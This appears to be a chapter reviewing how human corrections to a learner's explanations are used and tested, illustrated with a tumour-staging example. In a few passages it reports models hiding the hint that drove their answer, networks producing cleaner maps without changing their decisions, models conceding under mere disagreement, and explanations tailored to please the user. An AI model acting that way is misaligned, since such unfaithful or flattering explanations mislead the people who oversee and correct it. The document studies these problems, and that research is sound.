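The pathologist marks the watermark as irrelevant on every scan. The slope of z with respect to the watermark is simply w2, so a simplified version of the penalty adds λ·w2² to the average loss per scan. Retraining with different strengths gives these results:

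| λ | Weight of contact | Weight of watermark | Accuracy on training scans | Accuracy without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 1.16 | 1.48 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.12 | 80% | 80% |

With λ at 0.02, the watermark loses a third of its weight and would look paler on an attribution map, but the model still makes the same decisions. The decisions change only when λ reaches about 0.044, where the watermark's weight falls below that of contact. The correction also lowers accuracy on the training scans by ten points, so a developer who checked only scans from the first clinic would conclude that it had made the model worse.

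### Extra cases that vary the irrelevant part

The second route leaves the training objective alone and changes the data. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, describe a program called CAIPI, which adds explanations to the active learning loop:

1. CAIPI trains a model on the cases that already have labels.
2. It selects an unlabelled case, predicts the label and explains the prediction, for example with LIME.
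3. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that part. If both are right, the person does nothing.
4. For each marked part, CAIPI makes c copies of the case. It changes only the marked part, by filling it with random values or with values from another case of the same class, and keeps the label.
5. It adds the case and the copies to the training data, retrains the model, and starts again with another case.

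Teso and Kersting call this kind of loop explanatory interactive learning. Unlike the penalty, it works with any model, including those without gradients.

In the two-feature example, suppose the program adds one copy of every scan with the watermark value flipped. The watermark is then unrelated to the label, and retraining gives weights of 1.39 for contact and 0 for the watermark. Random values reduce the watermark's weight less per copy, because about half the copies keep the original value. With one random copy per scan, the watermark still matches the label in 70% of the enlarged data and keeps a weight of 0.85. With five, its weight falls to 0.27.

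Teso and Kersting found the same diminishing returns on pictures of clothing with grey squares in the corners. Test accuracy was 48.2% without corrections, 82.1% with one copy per training image, 85.1% with three and 85.8% with five. The gradient penalty reached 85.3%. These corrections were also simulated. In an earlier version of the paper, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), they assume for simplicity that the annotator finds every wrongly highlighted part and makes no mistakes.

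The earlier version also shows that the same corrections can affect one learner much more than another. In a task with small coloured images, two rules fitted every label, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. Corrections had little effect on a linear classifier that spreads its weight over many features, because it could keep using both rules. A linear classifier that concentrates its weight on a few features moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

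In relational tasks, step 4 is safe only if both the varied part and its relations to other parts are irrelevant. The definition of pT3 doesn't mention muscle, so a pathologist might reasonably mark the muscle on Scan B as irrelevant, although it lies between the tumour and the fat. If CAIPI replaces the muscle with tissue from elsewhere, and that tissue happens to be fat, the tumour in the copy touches fat. The copy should now be labelled pT3, but CAIPI keeps "not pT3" and so trains the model on a wrong label.

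### Feedback on concepts and prototypes

Some shortcuts occupy the same pixels as the proper feature. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) gives the example of coloured digits, where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are shuffled or inverted in the test. A simple network scored 100% in training and 23% on the test. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the map highlighted the zero, which was the correct region. The network had relied on the colour, but a person who marked those pixels as irrelevant would also have ruled out the digit's shape.

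Stammer and colleagues therefore split the network in two. The first module finds the objects in an image and fills in a table of their properties, such as shape, size, material and colour. The second predicts the class from the table, and its explanation marks the entries that most influenced the prediction. In one example, the class requires a large cube and a large cylinder, but every large cube in the training images is grey. A person can respond with "never focus on the color", and the system then marks the colour entries as irrelevant and penalises reliance on them, much as Ross and colleagues did. The feedback can cover one image, one class or the whole dataset, so a single sentence can replace thousands of masks. If the first module gets an object wrong, the person can correct its map of that object separately.

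They tested this on CLEVR-Hans, a set of artificial scenes with shortcuts they had built in. Feedback on the table steered the model away from shortcuts that maps alone could not reveal. As with a rule learner, though, a person can correct only what the table has entries for.

A concept bottleneck model has a similar design. The network first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes the label from that list alone. If it predicts "tumour–fat contact: no" for Scan A, the pathologist can change the entry to "yes" and see at once whether the label changes. This edit affects only this decision because it doesn't change the network. To change later decisions, the developers have to add the corrected entry to the concept's training data.

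Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with stored parts of training images. If one stored part is a watermark, a person can reject it once instead of marking it on each scan. ProtoPDebug, which Teso and colleagues list as a method of this type, also applies the correction through an extra term in the training objective.

### Comparisons on known shortcuts

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods under the same conditions. The tests used images of digits and clothing with grey squares in the corners, and ISIC19, a collection of skin images in which coloured patches act as a shortcut. Every training image came with a mask, so these corrections were also simulated from known answers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

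| Correction | Digits | Clothing | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Penalty using influential training examples | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| Reward for using the right area | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Added counterexamples, as in CAIPI | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
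| No squares in the training images | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |

(Grad-CAM and contextual decomposition are two other ways of computing how much each part of an image counted.)

On the artificial shortcuts, the original gradient penalty and the counterexamples both recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The penalty needed only a few dozen corrected images, considerably fewer than the counterexamples did. The penalty still worked when the researchers switched it on after 50 rounds of ordinary training. This matters for an interactive learner because people usually notice a shortcut only once the model has learned it.

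Friedrich and colleagues then replaced the correct masks with arbitrary ones. On the digits, the contextual decomposition penalty raised accuracy by 17.8 points with arbitrary masks, which should not have helped, and by 18.2 with correct ones. The content of the corrections apparently had little to do with its success there. Masks that covered only part of the square were enough for most methods, but not for counterexamples. Their gain on the clothing images fell from 29.4 points to 3.4, because the copies still contained the rest of the square.

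No method raised accuracy on the skin images, but the maps improved. Penalizing Grad-CAM maps reduced the score for how strongly they marked the patches from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues count this as a success for the explanations, but the network may have learned to produce cleaner maps while still making decisions in much the same way.

Overall accuracy may hide an improvement if few test images depend on the shortcut. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore also report accuracy for the group of cases on which a model does worst. They argue that the original penalty is weak because it checks the gradient only at the training image itself. A network could be insensitive to a slight fading of the watermark and still change its answer when the watermark disappears. Their penalty looks for the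 worst gradient in a whole neighbourhood:

```
λ · max over ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε  of  ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖
```

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant inputs and 0 for relevant ones, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the change ξ affects only irrelevant inputs. The number ε limits the size of the change, and ∇f is the gradient of the network's output. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so Ghitu and colleagues tried approximating it with random sampling, a directed search and a guaranteed upper bound. The last column below gives the best of the three on each dataset.

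| Dataset | No correction | Original penalty | Best new variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with squares | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| Skin images with added squares | 48.4% | 68.3% | 78.1% |
| Film reviews with an added shortcut | 0.1% | 64.7% | 83.0% |
| ISIC skin images | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% |
| Plant images | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% |

These figures, all for the worst group, suggest that penalties can help on real skin images after all. But the original penalty also lowered average accuracy across the ISIC groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. Results vary widely from run to run. On the plant images, the standard deviation for the original penalty was over 20 points, so smaller differences in the table mean little. Ghitu and colleagues report that masks for a fifth of the training examples can be enough. Their masks come with the datasets, so the experiments don't test whether people would draw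 correct masks after seeing an explanation.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) report a less favourable result in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and gave the model one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a background that went with the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. They knew exactly which pixels belonged to the clothing and used these as the person's answer. Penalties and rewards on attributions increased the share of the attribution map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on test images with randomly assigned shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

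The gains look so small compared with the earlier ones partly because the averages include settings in which the shortcut was weak and there was little to correct. But Dembinsky and colleagues chose how strongly to apply each method based on its accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts. A hospital that hasn't yet found the shortcut can't put together such images, so it would probably do worse.

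Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the models on images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut, to see which the models relied on. The extra images produced the most reliable shift towards the clothing when the shortcut was a square or a strongly predictive background. They helped much less with the colour cast, which remains on the clothing when the background is removed. Dembinsky and colleagues compare the attribution results to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise it directly. The comparison fits their data. A developer who has trained a model on an attribution map should therefore test the correction by changing the input rather than by looking at the map again.

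### New shortcuts and missing evidence

Suppose that the scans in the two-feature example also differ in brightness, and that brightness matches the label on 85 of the 100 scans. If the features make their errors independently, then once a strong penalty has stopped the model from using the watermark, brightness has a weight of ln(85/15), or 1.73, against 1.39 for contact, so the model follows brightness whenever the two disagree. At a clinic where brightness has nothing to do with the disease, the model is right half the time, as it was before the correction.

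Friedrich and colleagues saw something similar in the skin images. After they penalised the coloured patches, the network's maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible second shortcut that nobody had marked. A penalty only discourages the network from using what people have marked as wrong. Rewarding the network for using the right area doesn't stop it from using the shortcut as well, which may be why the reward failed on the clothing images. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining the penalty and the reward.

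Ross and colleagues used the switch from one reason to another to search for different models. They trained a model, marked the inputs it relied on most, trained a second model that had to avoid those inputs, and repeated the process. An expert can then choose the model with the best reasons. On the digits, the second model no longer depended on the squares and matched the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary digits, although nobody had specified where the squares were. In some runs, later models used the squares again, so an expert would still have to check each model.

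A person's marks can also exclude evidence that the network needs. If a pathologist marks everything in Scan B except the tumour and the fat as irrelevant, the penalty covers the muscle between them. Those pixels show that the tumour and fat do not touch, so penalising the network for using them may make it worse at telling Scan B from Scan A. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that human marks may be incomplete or too coarse, and that even accurate marks need not match what a network uses. They cite earlier work in which such guidance improved results when the test data differed from the training data but could reduce accuracy otherwise. They are more hopeful about marks with a firm basis outside human judgement, such as a map of physical stress around the tip of a crack.

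### Explanations as something to predict

The corrections described so far mark parts of a case or entries in a table. A sentence can state a relation directly, and a network can learn the relation by being trained to produce the sentence. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) applies this to agents, neural networks that learn to act by trial and error. In one kind of task, the agent must pick the odd one out from several objects. Whether an object is odd depends on the others, so a red block is the right choice among blue blocks but not among red ones.

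An agent learns this poorly from rewards alone, because a reward shows that a choice was right but not whether colour, shape or texture made it right. The researchers therefore also trained the agent to predict sentences. Some described an object's properties, and others explained why a choice had or had not earned a reward, for example because the object was the only red one. To predict an explanation, the network has to represent how the objects compare, and it can use the same representation when it chooses.

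The most helpful type of sentence depended on the task. In three-dimensional environments, reward explanations were less effective than descriptions of properties but better than no sentences at all. In a harder task, the agent had to learn to experiment to find out which property mattered. On the difficult levels, it learned only when given reward explanations, and adding descriptions improved the results further. The program that ran the environment generated the sentences, so they were always correct. They also explained the task, whereas a corrective explanation responds to a reason that the learner has given.

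### Verbal corrections to a language model

A language model can take a correction in a pathologist's own words, such as "ignore the watermark and check whether the tumour touches the fat". The correction's effect depends on where the system puts it.

The simplest place to put a correction is the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The correction can take effect at once and needs no training, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A new conversation starts without it, and in a long conversation the software may cut or summarise the passage containing it.

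A system with stored memory saves the correction as text outside the model and adds it to later prompts. The pathologist can read, edit or delete this text, which is much harder to do with a change to a network's weights. But the system has to select the corrections that apply to each request. If it searches for corrections that resemble the request, it may miss the one about watermarks when the request is only "stage this tumour". If it adds every saved correction to every prompt, a correction meant for one patient can affect the output for the next.

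Developers can put a correction into a model's weights by training the model further on examples, such as scans with the right label and a sound explanation. The correction then carries over to new conversations without taking up space in the prompt. However, the training can also change answers to unrelated questions, and later training can weaken the correction, so developers need to repeat their tests after every update.

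With all three methods, the model may change its stated reason but keep its old basis for the decision. This could easily go unnoticed. In the hint experiments by Chen and colleagues, the models often failed to mention the hint that had changed their answer. If developers train on explanations alone and reward those that don't mention the watermark, the model may also learn to stop mentioning it, and the pathologist would lose the clue that led to the correction.

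CAIPI's remedy also applies here. Developers can include pairs of scans that have the same label and differ only in the watermark, so that the model can't get both right by following the watermark. They can then test the model on new pairs in a fresh conversation, without the correction in the prompt. If its diagnosis changes when the watermark is removed, the correction has not worked, even if the explanation sounds good.

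## Running an exchange of explanations over several turns

In most of the correction loops described so far, the person's correction is final. The learner gives an explanation, the pathologist corrects it, and the learner updates to match. In a longer exchange, the learner could also flag a conflict between the pathologist's reason and a scan she labelled last week, and she might then revise her own view. Such an exchange needs rules about what each message contains, how to answer it and when to stop.

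### The PXP protocol

Baskar and colleagues provide such rules in the Predict and Explain Protocol, or PXP. Two parties, such as a person and a learner, discuss one case at a time. Each message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag. The sender chooses the tag by comparing its own prediction and explanation with the ones it has just received:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
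|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | RATIFY | REFUTE or REVISE |
| Predictions differ | REFUTE or REVISE | REJECT |

If the parties agree on only the prediction or only the explanation, the sender reconsiders before replying. It sends REVISE if its new prediction and explanation both agree with the message it received, and REFUTE if they don't. If the parties disagree on both, the sender replies REJECT without reconsidering. The tags INIT and TERM open and close a session.

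Designers decide what counts as agreement between explanations. For rule learners, Baskar and colleagues suggest treating two rules as the same if they differ only in redundant conditions and the names of variables. Explanations in ordinary language are harder to compare.

Suppose the learner has seen only Scan A and healthy tissue, so its rule is that any scan containing a tumour is pT3. A session on Scan A could run as follows:

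1. The learner opens with INIT, the prediction pT3 and the explanation that the scan contains a tumour.
2. The pathologist also predicts pT3, but because the tumour touches fat. She reconsiders, finds no reason to change her view, and sends REFUTE with her own explanation.
3. The learner turns her explanation into a constraint, searches again and finds the contact rule. It now agrees with her on both points, so it sends REVISE.
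4. The pathologist compares again, finds no disagreement and sends RATIFY.
5. The learner sends RATIFY too, and the session ends.

A session is one-way intelligible for the human if the human sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. It is one-way intelligible for the learner if the learner's tags meet the same condition. A session that meets both conditions, as this one does, is two-way intelligible. If the learner had been unable to change its rule, both sides would have kept sending REFUTE, and the session would have been intelligible for neither.

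Two parties could refute each other forever, so a bounded version, PXP(k), allows each such repetition at most k times. The proof that every PXP(k) session ends also assumes that both sides judge agreement the same way. Under that assumption, a party that receives REVISE can only ratify or close the session, because the sender has just adopted its position. But Baskar and colleagues use the tag more loosely in their illustrations. Their "lucky machine" gives the right label with a nonsensical reason and, each time the person refutes it, sends REVISE with another nonsensical reason.

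### Trials with a language model

Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, built a version of PXP and tested it with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One task was to diagnose 20 X-rays and write a report explaining each diagnosis. The other was to propose and justify a synthesis route for each of 20 drug molecules. The model always opened the session, and the session ended when both sides ratified, when either side rejected, or after ten messages.

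In the X-ray task, a database of diagnoses and reports by radiologists took the place of the human. A program checked whether the diagnoses were identical, and a second language model judged whether the reports were consistent. In two of the three drug runs, a chemist read the model's plans and replied. Chemist 1 had less training in chemistry than chemist 2 but more in computing. The table gives the number of sessions out of 20. For the X-rays, this is the median of five runs.

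| Sessions in which | X-rays | Drugs, first run | Drugs, chemist 1 | Drugs, chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange was two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| The human only ratified or revised | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| The human only ratified or revised, and revised at least once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model only ratified or revised | 19 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| The model only ratified or revised, and revised at least once | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

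Two-way intelligible sessions therefore made up 85% to 95% of the total, but this version of PXP made the standard easier to meet. Neither side could send REJECT until the session had passed a set number of messages, so early on even complete disagreement counted as REFUTE or REVISE. The program also tagged a message REVISE whenever the sender's answer had changed, even if it hadn't moved towards the other side's. A model that replaced one wrong diagnosis with another could therefore be credited with a revision. In the first drug run, the two sides agreed within three exchanges in eight sessions and after some refutations and revisions in seven more. Besides these 15 sessions, three others apparently met the definition without agreement.

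The zeros in the third row have different explanations. The database returned the same stored diagnosis and report every time, so it could never send REVISE. The zero for the X-rays was therefore inevitable and doesn't show whether a radiologist would have learned anything.

The chemists were free to revise, so their zeros are more informative, but the strict criterion excludes any session in which the human sends even one REFUTE. A chemist who refuted a plan and later accepted the model's view would not count. The pathologist in the Scan A session, who taught the learner the right rule, would not meet even the standard in the second row. Baskar and colleagues proposed a looser criterion, which allows the human to refute the machine if every session is one-way intelligible for the human and the human revises at least once overall. The zeros show that no chemist revised without also objecting,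 but not that the chemists learned nothing. Mestha and colleagues did not measure whether the chemists became better at planning syntheses.

### Why revisions needed a check

In the X-ray runs and the first drug run, the model kept a revision only if it improved accuracy on a separate validation set of labelled cases. In these runs, its accuracy on test cases rose as the sessions got longer. The runs with the two chemists had no such check. Mestha and colleagues report that, without this check, the human's messages could count as intelligible to the model under the protocol's definition even when the model performed no better.

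A REVISE tag records a change, which can be for the better or the worse. Suppose a model gets seven of ten validation scans right. After one comment from the pathologist, its revised reasoning gets eight right, and after another it gets five. If the model checks each revision against the validation scans, it keeps the first and discards the second, but without this check it keeps both. Baskar and colleagues' theory assumes that a party's performance improves whenever it revises to agree with the other, so the problem does not arise.

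Some of the improvement may therefore come from discarding bad revisions, whatever prompted them. To separate this from the effect of the explanations, researchers could have the model produce revisions without any human input and apply the same check. The runs with and without the check also differed in who played the human, and the experiment treated the stand-in's answers as correct by definition. The comparison therefore gives a good reason to check revisions but doesn't measure how much the check contributes.

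### Agreement and understanding

PXP's tags fall short of measuring mutual understanding, although *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a review of protocols for communication between agents, describes PXP as a formal way to capture and measure it. If a tired pathologist ratifies every message without reading it, every session still counts as two-way intelligible. A careful pathologist might ratify "the tumour touches fat" because she thinks "touches" means the tumour has grown into the fat, when the program only checks whether their outlines meet.

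The definition can also miss real understanding. Suppose the learner labels Scan B as pT3 because it contains a tumour. The pathologist replies that it is not pT3, because the tumour and the fat do not touch. She disagrees with both the label and the reason, so her tag is REJECT and the session counts as unintelligible, although she understood the explanation well enough to identify the mistake. The original protocol also gives her no chance to teach the learner, because REJECT involves no learning. Mestha and colleagues improve on this by delaying the first REJECT.

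Baskar and colleagues point out that a refutation is ambiguous, because someone who refutes a mathematical proof may have found a faulty step or may not have followed the proof at all, and the tag is the same in both cases. Their definition therefore doesn't count a session as intelligible if the person only refutes, although the principles they start from treat a refutation as a sign that the person understood. They apply both standards to the COVID-19 tool whose explanation left out an opacity in the lung. The radiologist who noticed the omission understood the explanation according to the principles, but the session fails the definition. The radiologist in effect ratified 17 of the tool's 30 test images, refuted 11 and rejected 2, and only the 17 count as intelligible.

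The results from the chemists also fit the view that ratification measures agreement. Chemist 1, who had less training in chemistry, ratified the model's first proposal in 12 sessions, and chemist 2 did so in 7. Mestha and colleagues attribute the difference to chance variation in the model's output, which is plausible with one run each. But chemist 1 may also have found less to object to because of having less training.

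The language model's revisions raise a similar doubt. In each run, the model refuted or rejected something from the human in at most two sessions. The humans may usually have been right, or the model may give way when someone disagrees. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) describes a way to distinguish these explanations. A model answers a yes-or-no question about a piece of evidence, then answers it again under one of several conditions. In one, the prompt contains only a request to reconsider. In others, the prompt also includes the opposite answer, attributed to another assistant or to one specialised in the subject, without any reasons. If the model changes its answer more often in those conditions, the cause is the disagreement or the claim of expertise, since the prompt contains no arguments.

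A hospital could add the same control to PXP. In half the sessions, the learner would receive the pathologist's explanation, and in the other half only a note that she disagrees. If the learner revised equally often in both, its revisions would not be evidence that it had used her explanation. The hospital could also test the pathologist by asking her, after she has ratified a rule, to predict the label the learner would give a new scan. If she has understood the contact rule, she should predict "not pT3" for Scan B.

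### Exchanging one argument at a time

A PXP tag does not identify which part of an explanation is in dispute. Rago, Li and Toni (2023), in *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, propose a design in which the parties exchange individual arguments. Each party has a private network of arguments that support or attack one another, and gives each argument an initial score between 0 and 1. A formula then adjusts an argument's initial score v according to the arguments for and against it:

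```
strength = v + (1 − v)·d     if the supporting arguments are stronger by d
strength = v − v·d           if the attacking arguments are stronger by d
```

A party accepts a claim if the claim's strength is above 0.5 and rejects it if below 0.5. When the parties disagree about a claim, they take turns adding supports or attacks to a shared network. The other party learns each new argument but chooses its own initial score for it. The exchange succeeds when both parties take the same position on the claim.

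Suppose the learner and the pathologist both give the claim "Scan D is pT3" an initial score of 0.4. Both know a supporting argument, "the tumour touches fat", with an initial score of 0.8. For the learner, the claim's strength is 0.4 + 0.6·0.8, or 0.88, so it accepts the claim. But the pathologist has noticed that the pale area beside the tumour is a tear in the tissue, not fat. She gives this objection a score of 0.9, which reduces the strength of the supporting argument to 0.08 and that of the claim to about 0.45, so she rejects the claim.

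The learner opens with the contact argument, which makes no difference because she has already considered it. She responds with the tear. What happens next depends on the score that the learner gives her argument:

| Learner's score for the tear | Strength of "the tumour touches fat" | Strength of "Scan D is pT3" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.88 | They still disagree |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.64 | They still disagree |
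| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Both reject the claim |

In Rago and colleagues' model, the designer chooses one score for everything a person contributes. They describe a machine that always uses 0 as unable to learn, one that always uses 1 as credulous, and one that uses a score in between as partly sceptical. The choice of score can settle a dispute in advance, whatever the quality of the argument. The shared network is still useful because it shows where the disagreement is. Here, the rule is fine and the error is in the program that identified the fat, so a developer would know to repair that program.

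The design assumes that both sides are truthful and that they agree on whether one argument attacks another once they know both. It also doesn't let anyone withdraw an argument, which would be a problem for a pathologist who realises she misread the image. Rago and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, where they gave the simulated humans random scores for new arguments and sometimes lowered these scores to imitate confirmation bias. The strongest argument was not always the most effective. The Scan D example suggests that this is partly because a strong argument has no effect if the other side has already taken it into account.

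### Dialogue compared with a fixed report

Rohlfing and colleagues (2021) start from how people explain things to each other. They treat explanation as a social practice that both partners build together, so the person receiving the explanation helps decide what needs explaining and how. On this view, a pathologist who asks what "touches" means in the program's explanation is contributing to that explanation. Baskar and colleagues show how to translate a question-and-answer dialogue into PXP tags, but PXP has no tag for a question in the middle of a session.

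Choosing one's own questions seems to help. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared a simple dialogue with a fixed report. The model in the study used facts such as occupation and age to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first predicted the income group of ten people without help. They then studied ten related cases with explanations, each followed by a slightly altered case as practice. Finally, they predicted the model's decisions for the first ten people, a test called forward simulation.

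One group received a report with all the explanations at once. The other chose questions from a menu, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one attribute changed, and the answers appeared in a chat window. Before seeing any explanations, the groups predicted the model's decisions about equally well. Afterwards, the dialogue group was significantly better (p = 0.004). The groups did not differ significantly in how well participants thought they understood the model or how confident they were in their final predictions. A satisfaction survey could therefore have missed the benefit.

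The participants who understood the model best typically began by asking which attributes were most important, then asked about individual attributes. Starting with individual attributes was more common among those who understood it least, who also asked fewer questions. The number of questions about individual attributes correlated with understanding at 0.51. More engaged participants may have both asked more questions and learned more, so these results are weak evidence that a system should impose the first group's order. Both groups rated the what-if questions as the least useful, although the best performers used them most.

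Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107, which weakens the main result. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with an irrelevant attribute planted as an attention check. But relying on that attribute could also mean that someone had misunderstood the explanations. If one format led more people to rely on it, excluding them would have distorted the comparison. The remaining groups were nearly equal, at 54 and 53 people, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. The dialogue also ran in only one direction, since participants could not correct the model.

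Engagement may explain much of the benefit of dialogue. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations between people and language models about social and political issues. Richer explanations were associated with greater gains in knowledge, but only through users' mental engagement with the conversation. The effects also varied with people's political efficacy, their sense that they can understand and influence politics. The result suggests that a long explanation is of little use to a pathologist who has stopped thinking about it, though this kind of statistical analysis cannot prove that engagement caused the learning.

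### Explainers that keep track of their user

A menu offers everyone the same questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should also keep track of what its user knows and misunderstands, and use this to decide what to explain next. The aim is for the user to understand the model better in return. The model could remember that a user doesn't know a technical term, explain something before the user asks, or give a short quiz to find gaps in the user's understanding.

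In the tumour example, such a system might detect that the pathologist never questions the word "touches". It could then show her a scan on which the program's definition of the word and the medical one give different results, and ask what label she expects. Her answer would be more informative than another approval.

Kim and colleagues present a research agenda and report no experiment. They recommend measuring success by whether users can predict the model's behaviour on new cases or get it to do what they want. They acknowledge that such conversations will be hard to compare, because both the person and the model influence what comes next. Language models can stand in for users in early tests, but the final evaluation needs real users.

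The proposal also depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues consider methods that inspect a model's internal workings a better fit for high-stakes uses in which the model might deceive its users. They note that even without deception, a model's picture of its user can affect its behaviour in unwanted ways. For example, a model that predicts the pathologist will approve of explanations about fat might mention fat and leave out the watermark that determined its answer. A rule learner offers some protection, because a language model could adapt the wording of an explanation while the content still came from the proof. The pathologist could then check the reworded explanation against the original rule.

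### Choices for a working system

The learner starts the exchange in Mestha's trials and in Rago's design. This saves time, but the pathologist sees a label before she has formed her own opinion, so she may simply agree with it. Mindlin and colleagues had participants make their own prediction before seeing the model's prediction and explanations, to encourage them to think. A hospital could likewise ask the pathologist to record a label and a reason first. If that is too slow for every scan, it could do so for a random sample and compare how often she agrees with the learner with and without this step.

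Overruling a diagnosis and changing the model need separate policies. The pathologist should be able to overrule the label for her current patient immediately, but a change to the model affects other patients. PEIRS, a tool for interpreting laboratory results that Baskar and colleagues use as an example, always revised its rules to fit the expert's correction. A pathologist with no programming experience expanded it from about 200 rules to 950 over some 120 working days. Its conclusions and explanations were both right in about 92% of cases. Giving the expert the final say can work when the expert is reliable and each correction is small.

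With several experts or a less predictable learner, a validation check is safer, as long as the validation cases don't share the learner's shortcut. If they do, the check could reject a good correction, such as the penalty on the watermark in the two-feature example. The learner should also be able to flag evidence against the pathologist's reason, such as earlier scans that contradict it, but she should decide whether that evidence is sound.

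If both sides refute each other twice without adding a new reason, repeating the rule is unlikely to help. The system should then switch to a kind of explanation that addresses their disagreement. If they disagree about whether an area is fat, it should show an enlarged image. If they disagree about whether contact matters, it should show a near miss such as Scan B, and if they disagree about what "touches" means, it should give the definition. The system should also switch when someone asks a question that the current explanation cannot answer, as in the Explanation Navigator by Xuan and colleagues.

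A routine case can reasonably end at mutual ratification. Before the learner permanently adopts a new rule, the pathologist should also predict the learner's answer on one or two unseen scans, because a wrong prediction would reveal a misunderstanding that the tags had missed. The system also needs a limit on the length of the exchange and a default outcome for when the two sides don't agree. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets a fixed number of rounds to allow for limited attention and fatigue. After each answer, the human runs a prescribed check and then accepts the claim, rejects it or asks another question. Requests for clarification use up rounds but don't count towards acceptance, and the claim is rejected if the rounds run out.

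In the tumour system, a rejected change proposed by the learner would not take effect. The patient would keep the pathologist's label, and the hospital could send the scan and the record of the disagreement to a second pathologist.

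## Testing whether people's explanations improve the learner

A pathologist could spend half an hour correcting a learner's reasons and get a model no better than if she had spent that time labelling scans. Benchmarks with simulated corrections cannot rule this out, and neither can Schmid and Finzel's test of rule constraints on artificial data, because nobody in those experiments had to spend time reading an explanation, finding the mistake and correcting it.

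### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses real people, who see the learner's own explanations and decide for themselves what to correct. A comparison group spends the same time giving only labels. Researchers then test both models on data in which the shortcut no longer works, such as scans without a watermark. A third group that sees the explanations but can give only labels also helps, because people who know a model's reasons may choose better cases to label even if they never correct those reasons.

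The time limit matters because corrections are slow. At 5 seconds a label, a person can label 120 cases in 600 seconds. If a correction takes 20 seconds more, the person can label and correct only 24 cases in that time. To be worth the extra time, each correction must improve the model as much as four more labels would.

A correction usually has to be worth more labels than this, because people also spend time reading explanations that contain no mistake. Suppose that reading takes 10 of the extra 20 seconds and marking the mistake takes the other 10, and that only half the explanations contain a mistake. The 600 seconds then cover 30 cases and 15 corrections. The person labels 90 fewer cases, so each correction must improve the learner as much as six labels would.

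The number of labels a correction can replace depends on the test data. In the earlier two-feature example, a strong penalty stopped the model from relying on the watermark, and no number of extra labels from the same clinic would have done so. But an experimenter who tested the models only at that clinic, where the watermark still predicts the label, would conclude that extra labels work better than the penalty.

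Studies of human feedback also differ in whether they measure success by the accuracy of the feedback, improvement in the model, or user satisfaction. Each can occur without the others. With the weakest penalty in that example, a pathologist could mark the watermark perfectly and be pleased to see it fade on the map, although none of the model's decisions had changed.

### EluciDebug: thirty minutes of labels or of words

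Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, came close to this standard with their email sorter, EluciDebug. It displays each word as a pair of bars, one per folder. Users can add words, remove them, or drag a bar up or down. The bars represent this probability:

```
Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)
```

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. The sums cover all the words the classifier uses. Suppose it uses ten words, which occur 20 times in total in the hockey folder, and three of those occurrences are "goal". The probability of "goal" is then (1 + 3)/(10 + 20), or 0.13. If a user drags the bar for "goal" up so that its p becomes 6, the probability rises to (6 + 3)/(15 + 20), or 0.26.

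If the number of imaginary occurrences stayed fixed, this correction would fade as the user labelled more messages. With ten times as many real occurrences of every word, the probability would fall to 36/215, or 0.17, close to the 0.15 it would have had without the correction. EluciDebug therefore increases the imaginary occurrences in proportion to the real ones, which gives 90/350 and keeps the probability at 0.26.

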